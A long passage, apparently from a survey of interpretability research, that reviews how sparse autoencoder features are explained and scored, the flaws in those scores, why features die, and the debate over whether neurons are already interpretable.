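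*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a second stage of training. The explainer writes several explanations of a feature, another model writes texts from each, and training favours explanations whose texts activate the feature strongly. Neuronpedia's label for one feature of Gemma-2-9B was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer identified the programming language Dart, and a text written from that explanation activated the feature strongly. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained explainer's explanations had a generative accuracy of 46%, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 39% for GPT-5's and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels.

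Both methods begin with existing labels, so the explainer learns to describe features in terms that earlier explainers used. He and colleagues also drop a feature from the second stage if no candidate explanation produces enough activity. This is reasonable because there is no successful explanation to reward, but it excludes the features that are hardest to name.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder without feature labels. One model turns an activation into text, another rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Because the text describes a whole activation, it does not name individual features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions also contain false claims about the input, and that the rate of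 false claims does not fall with training.

### Describing a feature by its effect

Certain inputs activate a feature, and the feature in turn affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods for describing features by their effects on the output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score possible next tokens, to find which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The other takes more computation. It amplifies the feature while the model processes random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then writes a description from the list of tokens.

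One example is a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact is very informative alone, but together they suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description matched a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and had a judge pick the texts that matched the description. Descriptions based on output tokens did better on this test, while those based on activating inputs were better at predicting which inputs activate the feature, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of description usually worked best.

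They also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one description generalised the other or added a different aspect. So a feature that looks familiar from its inputs can have an effect that its label does not suggest.

The output methods describe every feature in tokens, which limits how well they can explain features that match no existing human concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to struggle with features that words do not naturally express, such as those that track position in a text.

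### Reasons for a low score

*DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing these failures, points out that a low score does not distinguish failures of the SAE from failures of the explainer. If the feature is active on examples that have no common pattern, the SAE is at fault, and no short explanation would score well.

An explanation can fail because the explainer cannot recognise or express the feature's pattern. For instance, an explainer that did not decode the examples would have little evidence of what Bricken and colleagues' third base64 feature represents. A stronger explainer may know more or try more. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, though GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Paulo and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a person, which is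 little help with features that people cannot describe either.

Changing the form of the description may not help explain features that match no existing human concept. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language. The resulting descriptions were shorter, more consistent and about as accurate as free text, but a structured language can only combine the building blocks its designers chose.

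Even a capable explainer can miss a pattern if it is given the wrong examples. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly with explanations written from examples across its full range of activation strengths, and neither method was better for every feature. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. The full range also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation that covered them scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food, and the explanation scored 0.89, while examples from the full range led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Paulo and colleagues also expect 32-token snippets to hide patterns that depend on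 longer passages.

A feature may also have a simple effect on the model's output even though the text that activates it is hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next, which is hard to describe as a property of the preceding text. Its detection score was only 0.6. They also scored explanations of what features do when amplified, and features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure than those with high scores.

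Finally, scores depend on choices unrelated to the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compared SAEs of three sizes and varied the test text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. These pipeline choices accounted for most of the variation in scores.

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a low score by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. If different examples, longer snippets or a better explainer raise the score substantially, the feature had a pattern that the original run missed. If nothing raises it, the feature may be noise, or nobody may have tried the right change yet.

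### High scores from untrained networks

An explanation can score well because the test is easy. Suppose a feature is active only on "can't" and its label is "contractions with n't". Most random snippets contain no such contraction, so a scorer will correctly reject nearly all of them even though the label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues suggested using harder inactive examples, taken from text that activates a similar feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, and also uses different models for explaining and scoring.

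Accurately predicting a feature's activations does not show that the feature affects the model's behavior. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on how the model used the concepts named in the explanations.

Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt by running the pipeline on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for another they used the model as it was before training. They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain the features and score the explanations. Their main measure was the probability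 that the scorer rates a random activating example above a random inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The difference was clearer in small models than in larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

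The control suggests why the random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, the word "papers" always enters as the same vector, and each layer transforms that vector in a fixed way. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "papers", and an explainer can describe it easily. Heap and colleagues found this feature in an untrained model. It is real in that it reflects a consistent pattern in the network's activations, but it isn't something the network learned.

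They also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread tended to have low scores. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a high score. A high score is better evidence of learning for these features than for those that detect a single word. Ranking features by score alone would favour the single-word features, which don't require a trained model.

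The result covers only one family of models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. The result does imply that a high average score cannot show that a dictionary has captured learned computation.

### Scoring well without the explanation

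In fuzzing, the layout of the test can reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The pipeline cut the activating snippets to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. That token is almost always marked in the activating snippets and almost never marked in the inactive ones.

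Chen tested a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the text or the explanation. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same snippets using the explanations. A rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969, because inactive snippets have more of them, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active snippets.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version produced them. A wrong guess about the version would change only the positions of the marks in the inactive snippets. When he placed those marks at random, the ninth-token rule's balanced accuracy fell to 0.880, and the rule beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A wrong guess would not affect the counting rule, which does not depend on the marks' positions.

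The language models could have used the ninth-token shortcut but showed no sign of doing so. Three scorers each judged 11 activating snippets with no mark on the ninth token, and each accepted nine or ten. Eleven snippets are too few to establish whether the scorers used the shortcut, and Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

Chen also tested whether the position of the peak changes which features score highest, using simulation scores that a commercial model called Jev gave 49 features. Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored snippets and 0.331 on longer snippets cut at random positions. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not show that the cue reorders features, but he could not rule it out with one scorer and 49 features. On the randomly cut snippets, shuffling the explanations among features reduced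 Jev's score to 0.013, which is good evidence that the correct explanations contain real information.

Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software reuses a random seed, so 10 of every 50 activating test snippets had already been shown to the explainer.

These problems cast more doubt on the level of a score than on the ranking of features, which matters for any study that counts a feature as explained once its score passes a cut-off. Chen recommends reporting each score with that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks much less impressive when such a rule scores 0.97.

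### Scores and unmatched features

A score evaluates an explanation, so it can mainly show whether someone has now described an unmatched feature. If a description predicts the feature's activity on new text, rules out similar-looking inactive examples, and predicts better than rules that ignore the description, the feature is no longer unmatched. Passing these tests does not make the feature useful or new, since the feature for "papers" in an untrained network could pass them all.

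A low score does not prove that a feature matches no human concept, because it measures only the explanation that the explainer wrote. It is a reason to examine the feature again. The evidence that no concept matches is stronger if several explainers fail when given different examples, and if descriptions of the feature's effect on the output also fail.

Features whose labels are mostly right are easier to overlook. The label "words that start with b" for Zhang and colleagues' letter-b feature would probably score well on ordinary text, where exceptions such as "getBean" are rare, and the feature would then count as explained. The evidence against the label would be in the few snippets that the scorer got wrong, which can't be seen in an average score.

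When a feature's explanations keep scoring low, it helps to check whether its activating examples have something in common before trying to name it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) checks this with the intruder test, in which a judge must pick out the one example that does not activate the feature.

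## How many features are dead or unexplained

The intruder test needs several inputs that activate a feature, and some features have none. Researchers usually remove these dead features before counting how many of the rest they can explain. The share of features a paper reports as explained therefore depends partly on how it counts the dead ones.

### When a feature counts as dead

A feature is dead if it is never active over a stated number of inputs, but there is no standard number. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, check 100,000 inputs. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, check 10 million tokens, and Bricken and colleagues check 100 million. Others instead count a feature as dead if it is active on less than a minimum share of inputs. The survey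 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives 0.01% as an example and adds that the threshold should vary with the setting.

The number matters most for rare features. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is inactive on all of N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature active on one token in a million has a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but only about a 0.005% chance in a sample of 10 million. In real text the active tokens tend to cluster in a few documents, so the chance of missing a rare feature is higher than these figures.

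The effect of the window length on the count varies between dictionaries. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports on three dictionaries of 10,240 features each, for three layers of a protein model. With a window of 100 training steps, 580, 51 and 160 features were counted as dead, and with a window of 1,000 steps, 533, 9 and 155 were. Most of the "dead" features in the second dictionary were therefore only rare, while nearly all of those in the other two stayed inactive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, also found that many features it had counted as dead were occasionally active.

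Defining dead features by a minimum firing rate can be much stricter than defining them by a long period of inactivity. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a large group of features each fired on about one token in 100,000, and almost all the features in such groups were interpretable. A cut-off of one token in 10,000 (0.01%) would have excluded many of them.

### Why features die

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Suppose a feature's score on some input is −1.2, which ReLU turns into a strength of zero. If the weights change slightly and the score becomes −1.19, the strength is still zero, so the reconstruction and the loss stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and training on that input doesn't change the feature's weights. A feature whose score is negative on every input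 is stuck. In a TopK SAE, a feature with positive scores can also get stuck if it never ranks among the k largest.

Simon and colleagues asked why this happens to almost no features in some models and to most features in others. They split a feature's score at the start of training into two parts:

score = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here w is the feature's encoder weights and μ is the average activation vector. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one neuron in a layer always has a value near 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. Before training begins, a feature whose random starting weight on that neuron is +0.01 gets about 10 added to its score on every input, so it is always active. A feature with a starting weight of −0.01 loses about 10 every time, so it is never active.

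They measure the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists how much each neuron varies. For features that ReLU silences, they derive the share that is dead at the start:

share dead = Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N is the number of inputs checked. A middle layer of the protein model ESM3 has a γ of about 8. With N = 100,000, C is 4.26 and the formula gives 30% dead. With N = 10 million it gives 26%, so the share here also depends on the number of inputs. The share cannot exceed 50%, because about half of the features start with a positive first part. TopK can leave a larger share dead, up to 99.2% with 8,192 features and k = 64.

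The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and it predicts slightly too many dead features where extreme values are common. Still, γ ranked 454 layers from language, vision, protein and genome models well (rank correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK).

A stuck feature can recover only if something else in the SAE changes. Features that TopK leaves out revive when the features ranked above them weaken, which happens fairly quickly. Features whose scores are always negative revive only after the offset b learns the average activation. In experiments on artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million training steps.

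Besides a large average, high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties kill features. Features also die when activations vary in only a few directions, a pattern that *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) links to dead features in language models. In the genome model Evo 1, an extreme case, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those directions can get into the top k.

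### How to revive or prevent them

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead features a fresh start:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps.
2. For each one, draw an input at random, favouring inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.
3. Point the feature's decoder direction at that input, give its encoder a scaled-down copy of the same direction, and set its encoder offset to zero.

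The feature is then weakly active on inputs like the one drawn, so it receives a gradient again.

Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂. They also started each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. Without any remedy, up to 90% of features died in their experiments. With both changes, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

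AuxK also applies ReLU, so it cannot revive features whose scores are always negative. For these, Simon and colleagues recommend starting the offset b at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant part of the score. On the ESM3 layer, about 75% of features were dead with no remedy, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. On Evo 1, about 58% were still dead after training with centring, but rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally solved the problem.

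Newer methods leave fewer features dead by changing how the SAE computes or learns them. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights during training and reports almost no dead features, compared with about 20% in standard ReLU dictionaries of about 4,000 features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) bases the scoring function on cosine similarity, which cut the share of dead features in a dictionary for the language model Qwen3-8B from 77.4% to 28.2%.

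### Dead shares by dictionary size

Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and counted a feature as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the dictionary with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The number of live features still rose, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 12 million. In OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, only 7% of features were dead, so increasing a dictionary's size does not by itself increase the share of dead features.

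Dictionaries from 2025 and 2026 still range from almost none dead to almost all. (The residual stream in the table is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.)

| Model and location | Features | Dead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7, residual stream | 16,384; 32,768; 65,536 | 1.6%; 6.7%; 17.1% | *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* |
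| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7, attention output | 16,384; 32,768; 65,536 | 84.8%; 90.3%; 94.0% | *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | about 16,000; 49,000 | 77.4%; 89.4% | *Size Doesn't Matter* |
| GPT-2, middle layer | 8,192 | near 0% | Simon and colleagues |
| AlphaFold 3 (protein structure) | 8,192 | 72% | Simon and colleagues |
| Protein language model, layers 2, 4 and 6 | 10,240 each | 5.2%; 0.1%; 1.5% | *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* |

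The definitions differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Large gaps are informative, such as the one between GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, which had the same SAE settings. The share of dead features depends on the shape of the activations in a given layer and how well the training method handles it, not on whether the model is scientific. ESM3 alone ranges from over 80% dead features in early layers to under 20% in later ones, and the smaller protein model has hardly any.

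The number of dead features also depends on the amount of training. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), larger and sparser dictionaries needed more data to revive their dead features, and some never revived them all.

### Dead features and rare features

A dead feature has a strength of zero on every input checked, so it contributes nothing to any reconstruction and has no activity to explain. Without a remedy, its weights stay where they were when the gradient vanished, which may be their random starting values. If 65% of a dictionary's features are dead, that does not mean 65% of the model's concepts are hidden from us.

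Dead features leave fewer live ones to represent the same concepts. Simon and colleagues tested ESM3 dictionaries on 187 biological concepts and counted a concept as captured if some feature matched it with an F1 above 0.7. An ordinary dictionary of 8,192 features captured 73 concepts, while a centred one with only 2,048 features captured 100. The model therefore represented concepts that the ordinary dictionary had failed to isolate.

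Rare features are harder to classify because they may be meaningful. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high). It was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, yet its explanation had an F1 of 0.97. The study found no correlation between how often features were active and how well their explanations scored.

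Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found that 168 of their 4,096 features were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one input in a million. They could make sense of almost none of these 292 "ultralow density" features, which they suspected were an artifact of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that more than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them were active together on one particular input. The same direction appeared when he trained SAEs from different random starts, which suggested to him that it was a fact about the model, but he could not interpret it.

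Such disagreements are hard to settle because rare features provide so little evidence. A feature active on one token in a million will be active about ten times in 10 million tokens, too few to fill the 40 snippets that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer. False positives also reduce an explanation's precision more when the feature is rare. If a feature is active on 100 of 10 million tokens, and its explanation covers all 100 but also 0.1% of the rest, there are about 10,000 false positives and the precision is about 1%.

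An explanation that is too broad, such as "contractions with n't", can also score well if the test includes few similar-looking examples where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

### What people say when they rate features

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. One of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of a feature's activity, split into 11 equal intervals, and rated each interval separately. He scored his confidence in an interpretation, how well the active tokens and the feature's effects on the output each fitted it, and how specific it was. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

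Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The difference is too large to be explained by one rater's taste. The absolute scores are less certain, because the rater was an author and the dead and ultralow-density features had already been removed. The scale also gives higher scores to confident, specific interpretations, so, like F1, it cannot distinguish a feature that matches no human concept from noise.

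Later studies used more raters and simpler scales. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had raters answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" for 150 features of Pythia-2.8B and 192 of Gemma-7B. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) asked five raters the same kind of question and found similar answers for three types of SAE. This method is reasonable for comparing SAEs but poor for estimating an absolute rate, which depends on how one counts the "Maybe" answers.

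Interpretability ratings also depend on who the raters are. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated random features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons at 32.6. They often described features by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Yet the researchers themselves used the label "plural nouns" more than any other in that project. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted 101 features with that label.

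McCann points out that a label can be accurate without telling features apart. Of 722 features the researchers had labelled, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. Their notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features were specific to scientific text or to certain positions in a sentence, which the label leaves out. The collection probably exaggerates the problem, because many of its features relate to the same few concepts, and some of the features that share a label come from different layers, where one would expect repeats. But it shows that a feature can count as "explained" because it belongs to a known family, even if its own pattern hasn't been described.

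### Explained and unexplained shares

The table lists some published figures and what each one counts. The GPT-2 XL figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of neurons.

| Source | Model and unit | Test and threshold | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | All 307,200 neurons | Over 1,000 pass (about 0.3%) |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model, intervals of a feature's activity | Human rating above 8 out of 14 | Rated intervals, without dead and ultralow-density features | At least half pass |
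| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B, features | Lowest of five ratings, "not comprehensible" | Manually checked subset of 768 random features | About 10% unexplained |
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | SmolLM2 135M, features | Human accuracy on the intruder test above 80% | 56 features | One third pass |
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | SmolLM2 135M, features | Human accuracy on the intruder test below 30% | The same 56 features | One in seven unexplained |
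| McCann | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, features | Human label that no other feature shares | 722 labelled features | 17.9% pass |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3, biological concepts | Some feature with F1 above 0.7 | 187 concepts, centred dictionary of 8,192 features | 68% captured |

*Llama Scope* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate all 768 features from their 20 strongest examples, and a manual check of some features matched its ratings. Weaker examples are usually harder to interpret. On the intruder test, for instance, people were right 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall. A test that uses only the strongest examples will therefore tend to leave a smaller share of features unexplained.

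In the intruder test, too, the share of features counted as interpretable depends heavily on the threshold. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. Of the 56 features, one third scored above 80%, one in seven scored below 30%, and about half fell in between. These results could be summarized as "one third interpretable" or as "only one in seven uninterpretable".

The ESM3 figure counts concepts rather than features. Of the 187 concepts, 127 had a matching feature. Just 127 features, under 2% of the dictionary, would be enough to produce that result, so nearly all the features could match nothing on the list. The list also made matches more likely because it included only those concepts, out of 833, that features of another protein model had already matched moderately well.

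Some recent audits try to find out why features fail. *DECODE* describes a system for sorting all 16,384 features of a dictionary into five categories. One is for well-explained features. Two are for cases where the explainer missed what a feature's examples share, either a form, such as a word ending, or a context, such as a topic. The other two are for failures of the SAE, where several features divide a concept arbitrarily between them or a feature's examples have no coherent pattern. People label a small set with the help of three explainers and three scores, and a classifier uses their labels to label the rest.

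This is much more informative than a single pass rate, but the "no coherent pattern" category can include real patterns that neither the explainers nor the person recognised.

### Why there is no single rate

Even with one model, one test and one threshold, the pass rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 300 are dead, and 560 of the 700 live features pass a test. The pass rate is 80% of the live features or 56% of the dictionary. Only 140 of the 440 features that don't pass are unexplained, because the other 300 are dead and have no activity to explain.

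Filtering out rare features changes the rate again. If 100 of the live features are very rare and only 10 of those pass, removing all 100 raises the rate to 550 out of 600, or 92%, even though no additional features have been explained.

Some papers leave out features before measuring how many are interpretable. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports excluding features that were inactive on 100,000 inputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws its 100 test features from those that pass filters on activation and number of contexts, and calls this pool "interpretable features" before they are rated. In some early dictionaries described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fewer than half of the features were active enough for auto-interpretation, so counting all features instead of only the active ones could have halved the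 reported share of interpretable features.

All of these rates also leave out whatever the dictionary fails to capture, so a dictionary could have an explanation for every live feature and still miss a pattern the model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance by a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider that measure too generous because zeroing the activations does enormous damage. In an earlier version of their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they also say that many of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4,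 did not fit a single clear meaning.

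## Why a feature can look meaningless

A feature can seem meaningless even when it doesn't represent a new concept. The tool that displays it may hide the pattern, or the dictionary may have split the pattern across several features. The feature may serve a step in the model's own computation, or it may follow a quirk of the data. It may also track a real pattern that people do not perceive. These explanations make different predictions, so a researcher can often tell them apart.

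### Viewing tools that hide the pattern

The tool a researcher uses to view a feature determines which examples they see and how much of the surrounding text is shown. If the tool leaves out what the examples have in common, an ordinary feature looks random.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to do several unrelated things. In many of these cases, it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool used only earlier text as context, so it missed the connection.

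Snippets can also be too short. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The clues are scattered over the surrounding text, so a list of the tokens that activate the neuron most might show none of them. The study instead found the neuron by using the model's weights and a sample of text to approximate how several attention heads (components that bring in information from other tokens) jointly influence each neuron.

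A feature can look meaningless to someone who doesn't know how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Few readers would group those prompts by their content, and the automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

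A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts researchers search for examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the texts that activated a neuron most strongly could seem to share one concept in one collection and a different concept in another.

As with a low explanation score, a researcher can test whether the viewing tool makes a feature look meaningless by changing one part of what it shows at a time, such as by adding the text that follows or the feature's effects on the output. If this leads to a description that predicts new activity, the tool was the problem.

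### The claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that weak tools and ordinary training problems explain most of what looked like polysemanticity. If he is right, superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, and researchers could study neurons directly without first training an SAE.

His argument starts with InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. In 2019, he and Chris Olah also found a car feature that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no published circuit in which later neurons recover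 a feature stored this way.

He also retrained the model with the architectural improvements of later networks, keeping its size and data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were interpretable in the original, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. These coarser neurons are the most informative result, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will instead combine unrelated things in one neuron.

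For language models, his main evidence is a set of audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can take positive or negative values, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 the project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

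The two figures measure different things. The 1.7% matches the share of GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations captured more than half the variance. The 90% comes from a different model and counts poles with one main function. A neuron could have one main function and still fail the older test if the explanation was too vague to predict how strongly it activates on each token. So comparing the figures does not show how much of the improvement comes from better tools, better models or an easier criterion.

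Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to how neurons grow during training. A neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

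Under superposition, a neuron combines things because they rarely interfere, so they need not be connected by a chain of links. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training can therefore help to show whether superposition or a chain explains the combination. For a chain to be convincing, its links should appear in the right order in those copies, because a person can connect almost any two things in hindsight.

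Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation one includes. The Titanic neuron, for instance, activates weakly on stories about voyages more generally. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He kept a single number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

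Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2–4% of poles he does not understand amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

### The companion paper and the critics

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single computational role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

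Agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the "can't" feature showed, so a harder test is more informative. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

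Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their contribution to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The John neuron does not do this, despite its odd pair of inputs.

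Early reactions from other researchers were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, since one can read individual parts without understanding how they work together. Cammarata said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

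The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This makes it harder to trace everything behind a prediction in a large model, but it doesn't show that any one neuron is harder to read. inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90% figure.

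inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose routing depends much less on the token itself.

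testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on, and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is a reasonable request, because a description that works on familiar text may fail where a model behaves unexpectedly.

Even if neurons are mostly clean, dictionaries may still be necessary. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition in the neurons would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, so Cammarata's evidence about neurons can't show whether an unmatched feature from one of these SAEs is a misreading of something simple.

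### How a dictionary can distort a concept

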